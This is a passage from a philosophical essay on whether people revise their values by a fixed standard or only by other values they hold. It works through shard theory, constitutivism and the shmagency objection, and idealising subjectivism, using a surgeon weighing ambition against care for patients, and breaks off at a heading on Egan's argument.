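A defender of the fixed view might reply that the surgeon is no longer at the mercy of her impulses once she sits down to deliberate. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that deliberation cannot be what makes it possible to act for reasons:

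1. Deliberating is something people do voluntarily.
2. People do voluntary things for reasons.
3. If acting for a reason always required earlier deliberation, a person would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, and so on without end.
4. So some process that is neither voluntary nor deliberative must allow people to think and act for reasons, and it must also produce their deliberation.

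Arpaly and Schroeder think that counting deliberation a person might have done, but didn't, leads to a similar problem. Their conclusion fits ordinary experience, as when the surgeon remembers the patient's face on a Sunday evening and finds that she is already thinking about her career.

The regress argument does not show that a desire started the surgeon's thinking. In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser looks for an alternative to models on which people act for reasons by acting on their desires and beliefs, and also to models that require deliberation. He argues that acting for a reason involves taking something as a reason. If the surgeon can take the patient's fear as a reason without first deliberating about it, there is no regress, and she may not have needed a prior desire either. The regress argument does rule out a standard that operates only through deliberation,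 so any fixed standard must be able to affect her before she begins to deliberate.

### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory of how such unchosen influences might form. They did so partly because they hoped that understanding how people acquire values would help researchers give AI systems similar ones. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, defines a *shard* as an influence on decisions that experience has reinforced and that certain situations activate. For example, a man tells a joke and finds his friend's smile rewarding. His brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet his friend. After enough of these episodes, he has a friendship shard, which inclines him to spend time with his friend when the friend is nearby.

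As people understand more of the world, a shard can respond to things they only imagine. A child who reaches for a lollipop in front of her may later go looking for one in the next room. Shards also affect plans to change oneself. A father would refuse a pill that would make him stop loving his children, because he can foresee how unhappy they would be. Shard theorists say that shards "bid" for or against plans, which means only that they make the plans more or less attractive.

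In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope said that people's values include preferences between plans and also affect which plans occur to them. Someone wondering how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building thinks of a rescue, not of an explosion that would throw her body out. Similarly, if a job in a small hospital never crossed the surgeon's mind, her ambition may have influenced her reflection before she compared any options.

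Pope also discussed why people want to keep some features of themselves and not others. Someone may want to remain a good person, for example, without caring whether she remains better at one programming language than another. He attributed this partly to feedback from other people and partly to people applying their learned preferences about preferences to those preferences themselves. This is much like Hume's test, except that other people's approval has helped to form the attitudes used in the test.

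Writers who use shard theory disagree about which shards would survive if a person thought everything through. Some think all of them would count. On their account, people develop a general ability to plan, which serves all the shards but gives some more weight than others. They add this ability because an argument can change someone's conduct overnight, and the slow growth and decay of shards cannot explain that. The ability can also go wrong, because many shards are mere habits of response that a person has to interpret before she can treat them as preferences. She may talk herself into a neat ideology that leaves out much of what she cares about.

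Others expect reflection to favour the few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking. Feeling an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it is different from believing that ice cream is valuable, so a reflective person would plan around the urge as she would around a bad knee.

If all the surgeon's shards count and stronger ones count for more, her ambition heavily influences her judgment of whether to keep it. If the shards tied to reflective thinking dominate, her curiosity might outweigh her ambition merely because it is active when she reflects, even if it hardly affects her at work. That would explain why some values seem to rank above others, but it wouldn't make them better values. Both sides of this disagreement have so far offered conjectures but no experiments.

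### How simpler values absorb others

A broader value may also absorb earlier ones as special cases. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes this process as a search for simpler values, mainly with AI systems in mind. In one of Ngo's examples, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its consequences, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Ngo notes that people systematize their moral values far more than their tastes in food.

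Suppose a surgeon values honesty, kindness and courage, and notices that aiming to "help people flourish" would lead to roughly the same conduct. She could use the broader idea as a shortcut and still check her plans against her three original values. To give up those three values, she would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to outweigh them.

Ngo replied that values like these are not well defined on their own, since they don't settle what to do when honesty and kindness conflict, or even what counts as lying. The reader answered that people in such conflicts do choose, by acting on whichever value is stronger. Ngo finally made the claim conditional, saying that people will systematise their values *insofar as* they value simplicity, or value having clear preferences across a wide range of situations.

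This supports the composed view, because it makes simplicity one more thing that people may care about a lot or a little. Another reader suggested why they might. They may need simple values to reason about them explicitly, they may win status as moral philosophers by finding elegant theories, or they may want to show their neighbours that they hold approved values. They may also have carried over a taste for simplicity from science, where it works well. Several of these are ordinary first-order motives. If one of them explains why the surgeon wanted a single principle at thirty, her standard came from things she already wanted. But nobody in the exchange had evidence about which explanation is right.

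It is also unclear how completely one value can absorb another. Another reader argued that someone who adopts a simple rule has only described her values in simplified form, and that she will feel bad when following the rule leads her to act against them. Feeling bad doesn't prove that she still holds those values, since Stump's sailor feels guilty about drinking beer that he sincerely judges to be harmless. It would be better evidence if the surgeon kept finding excuses not to tell useful lies after deciding that honesty is only a means.

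### The missing agent

All these accounts seem to leave out the surgeon herself. It seems to her that she decides between her ambition and her concern for patients, but on these accounts the two pull her in opposite directions and she apparently just waits for the result.

Katsafanas takes Nietzsche's claim that a drive wills something to mean that the drive strongly disposes the person towards some end. On this reading, the whole person still does the willing. Treating each drive as a small agent with its own plans would not help, because we would then have to explain how each of those agents decides.

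Katsafanas explains in *Nietzsche's account of self-conscious agency* that drives work largely by affecting what people notice and feel. A man with an aggressive drive may mistake a cashier's distraction for a snub and believe he is rude to her only because she was rude first. Unlike an ordinary desire, a drive does not stay satisfied for long after a person reaches a goal. If the surgeon's ambition is a drive, she will want another award soon after she wins one.

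Some readers of Nietzsche think that a person is a unified agent when one set of drives dominates and imposes order on the rest. Katsafanas disagrees, because when a craving overcomes a struggling alcoholic, we do not regard his drinking as a model of agency. Katsafanas proposes that a person is a unified agent when she approves of her action and would still approve if she knew more about the drives that led to it. The surgeon approves of taking rare cases because she thinks she is advancing medicine. If she would stop approving once she learned how much the applause mattered to her, she is not a unified agent when she takes them.

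This account includes the agent without adding a separate judge. It is more demanding than Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction, because a person can be satisfied through ignorance. But a careerist who knows exactly why he takes rare cases, and is happy about it, easily passes the test. Unity therefore shows whose action it is, but not whether the value behind it deserved to prevail. Velleman, who also thinks accounts like these leave out the agent, looks for a motive that could play the agent's role in every action.

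### Whether reflection is a contest of strength

Suppose another of the surgeon's values outweighs her ambition. She will say she concluded that ambition mattered too much to her, but if the composed view is right, perhaps she should say only that it was the weaker desire. Its weakness might be the result of exhaustion as easily as of thought.

Spinoza gives part of an answer. He thinks a person can know what is good and still be overcome by other desires, because the desire that this knowledge produces can be weaker. Her judgment of what is best is therefore not simply a report of which desire was strongest.

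Katsafanas goes further, in a dispute with the philosopher Brian Leiter about how to read Nietzsche. Leiter finds two models in Nietzsche's writings. In one, drives cause both the action and the experience of deciding on it, but the experience has no effect. In the other, drives cause the decision, which causes the action. Katsafanas thinks both models leave out the effect of conscious thought on the drives. A runner may enjoy an ache that would distress her if it came from an illness. A man who believes sex is sinful finds his own desires partly repellent, and if he loses his faith, he may gradually come to find them simply attractive. Katsafanas also cites a passage of *Daybreak* on the wish not to stand out, which people experience as painful cowardice or pleasant humility depending on how their culture judges it.

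He claims that interpretation can redirect feelings, not that they need it to have any effect. An animal that stumbles into a fire will run from it regardless. *The Nietzschean Self*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book of that name, reports a related thesis, that conscious mental states have conceptual content and unconscious ones do not. If that is right, when the surgeon starts to call her restlessness "ambition" instead of "dedication", the new concept becomes part of what she feels and may change what the feeling leads her to do.

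Katsafanas calls this the vector model of the will. In this model, a decision adds one more motive to those a person already has, and sometimes that is enough to change the outcome. Alfano, in a *Draft review of Katsafanas's "The Nietzschean Self"*, thinks the name understates the idea, because reflection can change the force and direction of the other motives as well as add its own. This matters for the objection, because motives could compete on strength only if their strengths were settled beforehand.

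Redescribing a drive works slowly and may fail. Nietzsche came to regard pity as harmful, but he admitted in a letter of 1880 that his philosophy "totters after an hour's sympathetic conversation with total strangers". Brain studies of self-control bear on how much people can change in this way. Drives also affect how people describe them. Katsafanas accepts that reflecting on a motive does not suspend its influence, so ambition itself may have made "dedication" seem the right word.

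Even so, descriptions can be true or false, so the composed view allows a distinction between learning and exhaustion. If the surgeon's ambition fades because she is tired, she has learned nothing about whether it was worth having. But if it fades because she finds out that the frightened patient had asked for her by name, she has learned something about him, and it affects her because she cares about her patients. The view offers less guidance once she knows all the relevant facts and still wants both to look after her patients and to be famous. She then has only her other values to decide by, and a surgeon with different values could decide the other way without being mistaken.

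## The view that agency itself supplies a fixed standard

Some philosophers think the surgeon can decide by the aims that come with being an agent, as well as by her other values. *Constitutivism* is the view that certain standards apply to all agents because having those standards is part of being an agent. If this is right, the surgeon could lose her ambition, concern for patients and love of order and still have these standards, since a creature without the standards would not be acting at all. The fixed view would then be true, provided she could use one of these standards to judge her values.

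Enoch is the best-known critic of the idea, but in *Constitutivism* he calls it natural and attractive. Constitutivists hope that what agents are like can explain why people have reasons to act, without any need to believe in mysterious facts about what is worth doing.

### What a constitutive aim is

A *constitutive aim* is an aim that a person must have to count as doing a particular thing. Chess players aim at checkmate or sometimes, as Katsafanas notes, at a draw. Someone who moves the pieces with no interest in either result does not count as playing chess, even badly.

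The aim also gives players reasons. Velleman (1996) points out in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that a good reason to sacrifice a pawn is a reason for any player in that position, bold or cautious. The reason depends only on the inclination that makes someone a chess player. Even a man who wants to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old has to pursue the object of the game at least half-heartedly. If he moves his pieces aimlessly, the child can fairly complain that he isn't playing any more.

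Velleman thinks belief also has a constitutive aim, which is truth. The surgeon can imagine that an operation went well while knowing that it did not. To believe that it did, she or her mind must be trying to get the matter right, even if she would rather have comfort than the truth. Belief is a closer comparison to agency than chess is, because people decide to take up chess, but nobody decides to start having beliefs or performing actions.

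Constitutivists disagree about what action aims at. As Katsafanas summarises their positions, Velleman thinks agents aim to understand what they are doing and why. Christine Korsgaard thinks agents constitute themselves by acting, and do so by following Kant's categorical imperative, the principle of acting only on rules one could will everyone to follow.

### Korsgaard on valuing one's humanity

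Korsgaard's earlier book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) contains her best-known argument for a standard that every agent shares. Applied to the surgeon, it goes roughly like this:

1. The surgeon can step back from her desires. She notices that she wants the rare case, and she can ask whether to act on that desire.
2. Once she has asked, the strength of the desire does not answer her. She needs a reason.
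3. Her reasons come from her *practical identities*, which are the descriptions under which she values herself, such as doctor, mother or friend. As a doctor, she has a reason to stay with the frightened patient.
4. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
5. Her need to have some identity does not come from being a doctor or a mother. It comes from her humanity, by which Korsgaard means her being a reflective creature who needs reasons in order to act.
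6. So if she values any of her identities, she must also value her humanity.

Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, meaning that people can share them, and that the surgeon must therefore value other people's humanity as well as her own.

Critics often reject the sixth step. The surgeon's reflective nature may explain why she needs an identity, even if she doesn't value that nature. A man with a headache values aspirin because of his headache, but he doesn't value the headache. The surgeon might similarly see her need for reasons as a nuisance and envy her cat for not having it. Korsgaard could reply that the man wants aspirin only because he cares about being free of pain, and that by the same reasoning the surgeon must care about having reasons for what she does. That seems right, but someone could care about having reasons without caring about humanity in any sense that would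 affect how she treats her patients.

The earlier steps do little to limit what a person may value. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso might find his identity in a code of loyalty and revenge, and that this identity would give him obligations, just as a doctor's does. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has obligations of a sort, but held that he also has a deeper obligation to give up his role. To show this, she needs both the disputed sixth step and the argument that reasons are public.

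### Velleman's motive

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman took up the problem of the missing agent. He wanted to find a place for the agent among the mental events that lead to an action (*Agency and Alienation*). On the standard account, a desire and a belief together cause a person to act. *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks 2004) describes two kinds of case in which this seems insufficient. An addict's craving and his belief about where his dealer is may send him to the dealer while he feels like a bystander. An unconscious motive may lead someone to offend a friend without intending to.

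Velleman asks what an agent contributes when she does act intentionally. She reviews her motives and adds her weight to some of them. Whatever plays this part in her mind cannot be a motive she might review and disown, because she conducts the review herself. This rules out second-order desires, and Velleman thinks it rules out Watson's values as well, since people can feel alienated even from their values. He proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this part. If the surgeon asks whether she should keep caring about reasons, she is asking for a reason, so she is already acting on that desire. She can escape it only by ceasing to deliberate. Frankfurt's regress does not arise, because no further desire has to endorse this one.

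According to Velleman, anything that makes an action intelligible to the person who performs it counts as a reason. The desire to act in accordance with reasons is therefore also a desire to do what makes sense to oneself.

In the 1996 paper, he tentatively describes the aim of action as conscious control of one's own behaviour, and he gives an example. A child knocks a glass off a table, and a man's hand shoots out to catch it before he knows what he is doing. Later an older child lifts the glass and calls "Here, catch!", and this time the man catches it intentionally. He wants to save the glass both times, but the second time his desire for conscious control holds him back until he accepts that he is going to catch it. The same desire then adds to his motivation, because catching the glass is what he has already accepted he will do.

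On this account, as on the composed view, the agent takes part in her actions through one more motive, but she cannot lose this motive while she remains an agent. The account is less appealing to anyone who doubts that the agent was ever missing. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the standard account of action and argues that we should look for the agent in the world she inhabits, not in the workings of her mind.

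### The shmagency objection

In 2006 Enoch argued that a constitutive aim could not be the ultimate source of people's reasons, even if every agent had one. His argument has five steps:

1. The aim of an activity gives a person reasons only if she has a reason to take part in the activity.
2. Agency is like other activities in this respect.
3. So the aim of agency gives a person reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
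4. The aim of agency cannot supply that reason, since it gives her no reasons until she has one.
5. So there is at least one reason that constitutivism cannot explain.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates the first step with a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be her best chess move, but she should leave the building.

Enoch also imagines a *shmagent*, a creature much like an agent but without the constitutive aim of agency. If a constitutivist tells it that it cannot act without this aim, the shmagent can reply that it is content to perform "shmactions" instead. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes part of its speech: "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." The shmagent could give this reply whatever aim a constitutivist proposed, so the objection does not depend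 on the details of Korsgaard's or Velleman's theory.

### The reply from inescapability

Ferrero rejects the second step because he thinks agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency has the largest "jurisdiction" of any activity, meaning that people exercise it whenever they do anything intentionally, including playing chess, giving it up or pretending to play it at gunpoint. Second, agency is *closed* under reflection. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether to be one, because only agents weigh reasons. Anyone who seriously asks Enoch's question is therefore already an agent. A real shmagent that happened to make the same sounds would not be asking anything, so it would pose no challenge.

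Enoch suggested that a person who cannot leave the game of agency might still play it under protest, without accepting its aims. Ferrero replies that the comparison with other games fails here too. Someone who only goes through the motions of chess is not really playing chess, but she is still really acting, because she is pretending intentionally.

Silverstein defends constitutivism too, but thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word for agency, because people escape it every time they fall asleep. Korsgaard and Katsafanas say that any attempt to avoid acting is itself an action. Silverstein answers that he can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but he can still leave.

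He thinks the question "Why be an agent?" is ambiguous. On one reading, an agent is asking whether to remain one, as people do when they consider taking a nap, or as a soldier does when he considers throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. These are real questions, but the aim of agency settles them, even when the answer is to stop being an agent. If the aim were pleasure, for example, it might sometimes give people a reason to stop pursuing pleasure altogether, because they often enjoy themselves more when they are not trying to.

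The question might instead be about a creature that is not an agent. Silverstein thinks the question would then make no sense, because such a creature cannot do anything for a reason and so cannot have reasons to do anything. We could say that rocks perform "ractions", but that would not show that there are any reasons for raction.

This reply assumes that only creatures capable of reasoning have reasons, which Enoch seems to deny. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* agrees with Silverstein that agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, thinks the usual reply overlooks shmagents who consider from outside agency whether to become agents. He concludes that nobody has yet answered the objection.

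### Enoch's rejoinder

Enoch replied that his critics had confused being unable to avoid an aim with having a reason to follow it. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), he says that the norms of agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. He describes himself as a grudging patriot who thinks patriotism is unjustified but can't help caring how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. Someone who tells him that he cares is right, but hasn't told him whether he should.

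He also denies that the shmagent must be able to take part in a debate. Suppose a philosopher wrote a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts philosophers. She might look foolish for writing it, but other people who write papers would still need to answer her argument. Similarly, agents may face a problem about agency even if no shmagent could coherently state it.

Both examples are weaker than they look. Enoch can disown his patriotism because he has other convictions to judge it by. The surgeon cannot disown the aim of acting for reasons in the same way, because disowning it for a reason would mean relying on it. The philosopher in the second example has an argument against writing papers, but Enoch has no comparable argument that people should not be agents. He only asks for a justification, and asking for one is not evidence that there is none.

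Still, constitutivists cannot meet that request merely by showing that shmagents argue badly. Silverstein thinks they have to explain what a reason is, namely a consideration that bears in the right way on the constitutive aim of action. If that account is correct, it is a mistake to ask for a further reason to care about the aim. Silverstein notes that Enoch himself allows that such an explanation might be available. The disagreement is then about whether this account of reasons is true, and the fact that the surgeon can't stop being an agent while she deliberates does not settle that.

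Enoch's objection concerns whether the aim has authority, not whether people can lose it. Even if he is right, the surgeon may have an aim that is unrevisable in principle, but that aim need not be reflectively stable. Ferrero warns against confusing closure with stability, because an agent who reflects on her agency may not approve of it.

### Whether the aim favours one value over another

Even if constitutivists are right about all this, the surgeon still wants to know whether to give up her ambition. Velleman distinguishes the *formal object* of an activity, which is whatever counts as success in it, from its *substantive object*, which specifies what success consists in. In chess, winning is the formal object and checkmate is the substantive one. Nobody could play a game knowing only that the object was to win, or hunt for something knowing only that it was the quarry. Telling the surgeon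 to do what she has most reason to do wouldn't help her either. She already wants to do that, but she doesn't know whether advancing medicine or comforting a patient is the better reason.

Speaks finds a related problem in Velleman's 1992 argument, which seems to rely on two different desires. A person plausibly cannot lose the desire to act for reasons and remain an agent, but this desire does not help the surgeon choose, because she has reasons for taking the rare case and reasons for taking the routine one. The desire to act for the *best* reasons could help her, but people can lose it and still act. Weakness of will raises a similar difficulty. If the surgeon takes the rare case while fully believing she should not, she has still acted. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* cites such cases against the view that practical reasoning must always seek a justification.

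An aim can be the same for everyone without favoring some of their values over others. The rules of grammar apply to everything the surgeon says and rule out some strings of words, but she can follow them whether she praises ambition or condemns it. Checkmate is also the same aim for every chess player, but in a given position it makes some moves better than others. The aim of agency would have to favor some values over others in the same way to determine which value the surgeon should drop.

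Velleman's aim of making sense to oneself is partly like checkmate, because some choices make more sense than others. But what makes sense to the surgeon depends on what she already cares about. If she has chased prestige for fifteen years, taking another rare case may be the most intelligible thing she could do. A colleague who had spent those years on routine patients would find the same choice baffling. If the surgeon's values changed, the choice that made most sense to her would probably change too. Her aim would stay the same, but her first-order values would do much to determine which choices achieved it.

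Korsgaard's standard would rule out more. If the surgeon must value everyone's humanity, she always has a reason not to treat a frightened patient as material for a paper, whatever else she comes to care about. But she could still look after her patients properly and spend her evenings campaigning for awards. The standard limits how she may pursue prestige without settling how much she should care about it, and even this limit depends on the most disputed parts of the argument.

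Silverstein distinguishes Enoch's objection from that of the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who doubts whether the aim of action has enough content to guide people's choices. Setiya's objection matters more for the surgeon's decision. If she used an unchanging requirement of intelligibility to rule out even a few combinations of values, the fixed view would be true, but she would still need her first-order values to choose among the rest.

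Velleman's later work does try to derive more from intelligibility. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2009 book *How We Get Along* argues that people understand themselves more easily when others understand them too, and that this favours honesty and a shared way of life. This argument might count against the surgeon's present habits. If she tells colleagues that she chooses cases on medical grounds when she is really thinking about awards, she has to keep track of two accounts of her choices, and her colleagues will find some of those choices puzzling. She could solve this problem by giving up her ambition, but also by admitting to it.

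## Who sets the terms of ideal reflection

The surgeon might choose between giving up her ambition and admitting to it by asking what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. *Idealising subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some idealisation procedure. Idealising subjectivists think that the improved person's attitudes make things valuable for her, and that there are no further facts about value for her to get right. By contrast, a perfect historian would believe that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but her belief would not make it true.

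The view allows people to be wrong about what is good for them even if nothing is valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also imagines that he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. The marriage would be bad for her and eating pineapple would be good for him, whatever they want now.

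Versions of the view differ about what the procedure includes. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick required "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get what one wants. Lewis's ideal conditions similarly require people to imagine the options fully and accurately, but not to know every fact.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), says that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent and unified set of desires. A person's fully rational self advises her actual self rather than serving as a model to copy. Watson's furious squash player, if he were fully rational, might calmly cross the court and shake his opponent's hand. But his fully rational self would advise his actual self to go straight to the changing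 room. Smith also thinks that reasons exist only if all fully rational people would agree in what they want done in given circumstances.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole in 2004, when he proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI system. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The system would act only where these wishes agreed.

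These procedures could give the surgeon different answers. Lewis's would have her vividly imagine a career of routine operations, and she might find that she still wanted awards. Smith's might remove her ambition because it fits badly with her other desires. Yudkowsky's would from the start take into account her wish to care less about prestige. Each procedure is a standard of revision, so whether the surgeon has a fixed standard depends partly on what makes one procedure right for her.

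### Why idealise at all

Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise a person's desires. As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch compares idealising to changing the battery in a watch. People change the battery because there is a correct time and a watch with a flat battery may not show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, they would not have this reason. Likewise, the obvious reason to improve someone's desires is that better desires are more likely to be for what is really valuable. Subjectivists can't give this reason, because they deny that anything is valuable independently of that person's desires.

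Subjectivists could answer that idealised desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch thinks that idealising for this reason only adjusts the theory to give the answers they already wanted. Subjectivists could also point out, as Lewis does, that people ordinarily trust a desire more when they know its object well. Enoch replies that people do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that they are discovering independent facts about value. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. This exception is large, because Lewis and several other well-known subjectivists present their theories that way.

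Sobel thinks a better answer is that the idealisation aims at existing facts about what the options would be like, not about how good they are. In his example, testers who want to find out which ice cream someone likes best might cleanse her palate between flavours and change the order, in case toothpaste affects the first one. They can do this without any view about which flavour she likes or ought to like. Similarly, suppose the surgeon wants to run her department because she imagines grateful trainees and interesting decisions, when the job is mostly budgets and complaints. In a sense, she wants the job she has imagined rather than the real one. Sobel thinks subjectivists can give more authority to informed desires because those desires respond to what their objects are really like.

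Enoch also claims that subjectivists should prefer actual desires by default, since they want a person's good not to be alien to her. Sobel finds this unconvincing, because visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good and don't feel threatened by the new desires the answers may give them.

The ice cream test works well partly because the taster already wants whichever flavour she will enjoy most and only needs information about how to get it. But the surgeon may know exactly what applause and gratitude are like and still wonder how much each should matter to her. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. He argues that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

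### A procedure that is the same for everyone

If Sobel is right, subjectivists can justify at least one part of the procedure without appealing to the surgeon's own attitudes. They would give her full information about her options and see what she then wanted. This standard would be the same for everyone and would not change with her values, as the fixed view holds.

But there may be no single standpoint from which a person could be fully informed. Sobel raised this doubt in 1994, and the philosopher Connie Rosati raised a similar one in 1995. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. The surgeon would have the same trouble with careers. To know what it is like to spend forty years as a village doctor who never thinks about fame, she would have to lack the memories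 of fame that she needs for the comparison. She might forget each career before living the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who remembered a thousand careers might be bored by all of them, and it isn't clear why her boredom should decide what is good for a woman who will have only one. In 2009 Sobel still thought that an idealisation loses its best rationale to the extent that it cannot forecast perfectly.

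People may also not want full information. Suppose a widow would rather never find out whether her husband was faithful, so that she can go on loving the man she remembers. If the procedure begins by telling her, it overrides her preference before she can reflect on it. Some subjectivists will call her preference a mistake, but they need a reason other than her lack of information.

Even if the fully informed standpoint exists, it would correct the surgeon's desires that depend on false beliefs but would not settle conflicts between her ends. Followers of Hume should expect this, because they think people cannot work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone. If the surgeon cannot work out how to weigh a patient's fear against a medical discovery from the facts she knows now, it is hard to see how learning all the remaining facts would help.

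Defenders of the procedure can add more instructions, such as asking the surgeon to reflect calmly, imagine other people's feelings or prefer simple principles. But each instruction needs a justification. When the surgeon is calm, she may care less about the frightened patient than when she has just been holding his hand. Anyone who trusts her calm judgment more has taken a view about which of her attitudes deserve trust. Physicists have a reason to prefer simple theories if such theories tend to be true. But if there is no independent truth about what the surgeon should value, she doesn't have this reason to prefer simple values.

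The same difficulty arises when experience changes what someone cares about. If the surgeon vividly imagined every hospital death in the world, she might stop being moved by any of them. We would probably say she had been numbed, not that she had learned how little death matters. But she would have no false beliefs, and subjectivists cannot say she had lost sight of an independent truth about death. To rule out the numbing, they have to rely on someone's attitudes, most naturally her own.

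### Letting her present attitudes choose

The surgeon already has opinions about how to reflect. She trusts her old teacher's advice more than a rival's flattery, and she distrusts anything she decides after a night on call. If these opinions determine the procedure for ideal reflection, it includes a good night's sleep because she thinks tired people judge badly.

But her opinions may conflict. On Sundays she thinks that people see their lives clearly only from a distance, but on Mondays, back on the ward, she thinks that nobody should make decisions about patients without looking at them. She can't use the procedure to settle this conflict, because the conflict is about what the procedure should be. Similarly, a committee that disagrees about how to vote can't settle the matter by voting. We could predict her decision on a particular Sunday or Monday, but it might depend on the weather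 or on which colleague she had just met. Treating one of these decisions as her real plan for working out her values would take a good deal of interpretation.

It is also unclear why the surgeon should judge her other values by her opinions about reflection, but not judge those opinions by her other values. The opinions don't have authority just because they are higher-order. As Sobel notes, Smith too thinks that followers of Hume have no reason to prefer a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger. Suppose the surgeon's favourite procedure for reflection requires consistency and would therefore remove her ambition. She may value consistency, but she also values being admired, and subjectivists need to explain why she should give up the second value for the first.

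People change their minds about how to reflect, which suggests that they can be wrong about it. The surgeon could not be wrong about it if her present opinions determined the right procedure. If her procedure led her to conclude that she should stop loving her daughter, she would suspect the procedure. She would then be judging it by one of the first-order values she was supposed to use it to judge.

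We also think other people reflect in the wrong way. A man brought up in a strict sect might believe that only the leader's sermons can improve his judgment. On this version of the view, what is valuable for him is whatever he would care about after hearing many sermons. One could object that he would not trust the sermons if he knew more.

### Letting her idealised attitudes choose

That objection appeals to the attitudes the man would have after reflection, but those attitudes depend on how he reflects. He may reject the sermons if he reads widely, but will probably trust them even more if his reflection consists of listening to them. Defining the right procedure as the one he would choose after reflecting in the right way would be circular.

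Instead we could require that someone with the attitudes a procedure produces would choose that procedure. Wide reading may pass this test, but so may the sermons, since people who have heard enough of them come to value obedience and see the sermons as the way to it. Almost any procedure could pass if it also taught people to admire its results. The test therefore allows far too many procedures, including some that have little to do with what the person cared about at the beginning.

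A compromise would start from the surgeon's present opinions and let her check each step. She might reflect for a year or ask ten thoughtful friends to look for mistakes, but wherever she stops, she can ask whether further checking would have changed the result. In ordinary life this hardly matters, because she has to draw up her operating list by Friday and needs only a procedure that is better than not thinking. But idealising subjectivists say that the result makes things valuable for her. If another year of reflection would change it, they have to explain why the earlier result counts.

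Yudkowsky's proposal still requires these choices. He wanted the extrapolation itself to follow people's wishes about how to carry it out. He may mean their present wishes, which could conflict or be foolish, or the wishes they would have after extrapolation, which depend on how the extrapolation is done.

### When procedures agree and when they do not

It might not matter which procedure is right if they all lead to the same conclusion. Smith hopes that all fully rational people would agree, but the surgeon needs only her own reasonable procedures to give the same result. If thinking alone, talking to her teacher and spending a month on the wards would each lead her to care less about prestige, she doesn't have to decide which of them is best.

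Her values may instead be path-dependent, meaning that they depend on the order of her experiences. Suppose she could spend a year in a poor rural hospital and a year in a famous clinic. If she goes to the rural hospital first, she may find the clinic vain. If she goes to the clinic first, she may find the rural hospital dull and hurry back to the clinic. She also can't simply count how many procedures agree, because she first has to decide which ones to count. She will leave out the sermons, which the man from the sect will include.

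Subjectivists could also accept some indeterminacy. There are bald men even though no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins. Similarly, it may be clear that the surgeon should not devote her life to humiliating junior doctors, because she would reject that life after any procedure she could take seriously. If some of those procedures favour research and others favour her ward, there may be no fact about whether she should put research first. This reply seems sensible, and it preserves the idea that she can make mistakes. But she already knew that she shouldn't humiliate junior doctors. She was troubled by the choice between research and the ward, and there she would have to decide for herself what kind of doctor to be.

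The surgeon already cares about her patients, so if she deferred to the procedures and gave up that concern because of an arbitrary result, she would lose something that matters to her now. One could argue that she should defer anyway, because she gains if the procedures agree and loses nothing if they disagree, since in that case no answer is better than any other. But that reasoning suits someone who has no firm values yet.

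### Blackburn on moral error

Choosing calm over alarm, or reading over sermons, as conditions for ideal reflection looks much like making a moral judgment. The philosopher Simon Blackburn accepts that it is one. He is an *expressivist*, so he thinks moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe moral facts. He is also a *quasi-realist*, because he hopes to show that expressivists can still say the things that tempt people to believe in moral facts, such as "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken". Expressivists find this sentence hard to explain because a belief is mistaken if it misrepresents the world, but disapproval doesn't represent anything.

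In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn explains the worry that he is mistaken as a worry that his opinion would change if he had more of the qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he never does. If the surgeon thinks there is nothing wrong with choosing cases for the sake of papers, she can worry that she would think otherwise with more sympathy. She counts more sympathy as an improvement because she admires it. A colleague who admired toughness might call the same change a decline.

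Blackburn thinks the standards people use to improve their moral opinions are moral opinions too. He compares inspecting them to standing on one part of a boat to examine the rest. His account fits the composed view well, but it makes it hard to see how someone could be wrong if her standards and other opinions support each other.

### Egan's argument

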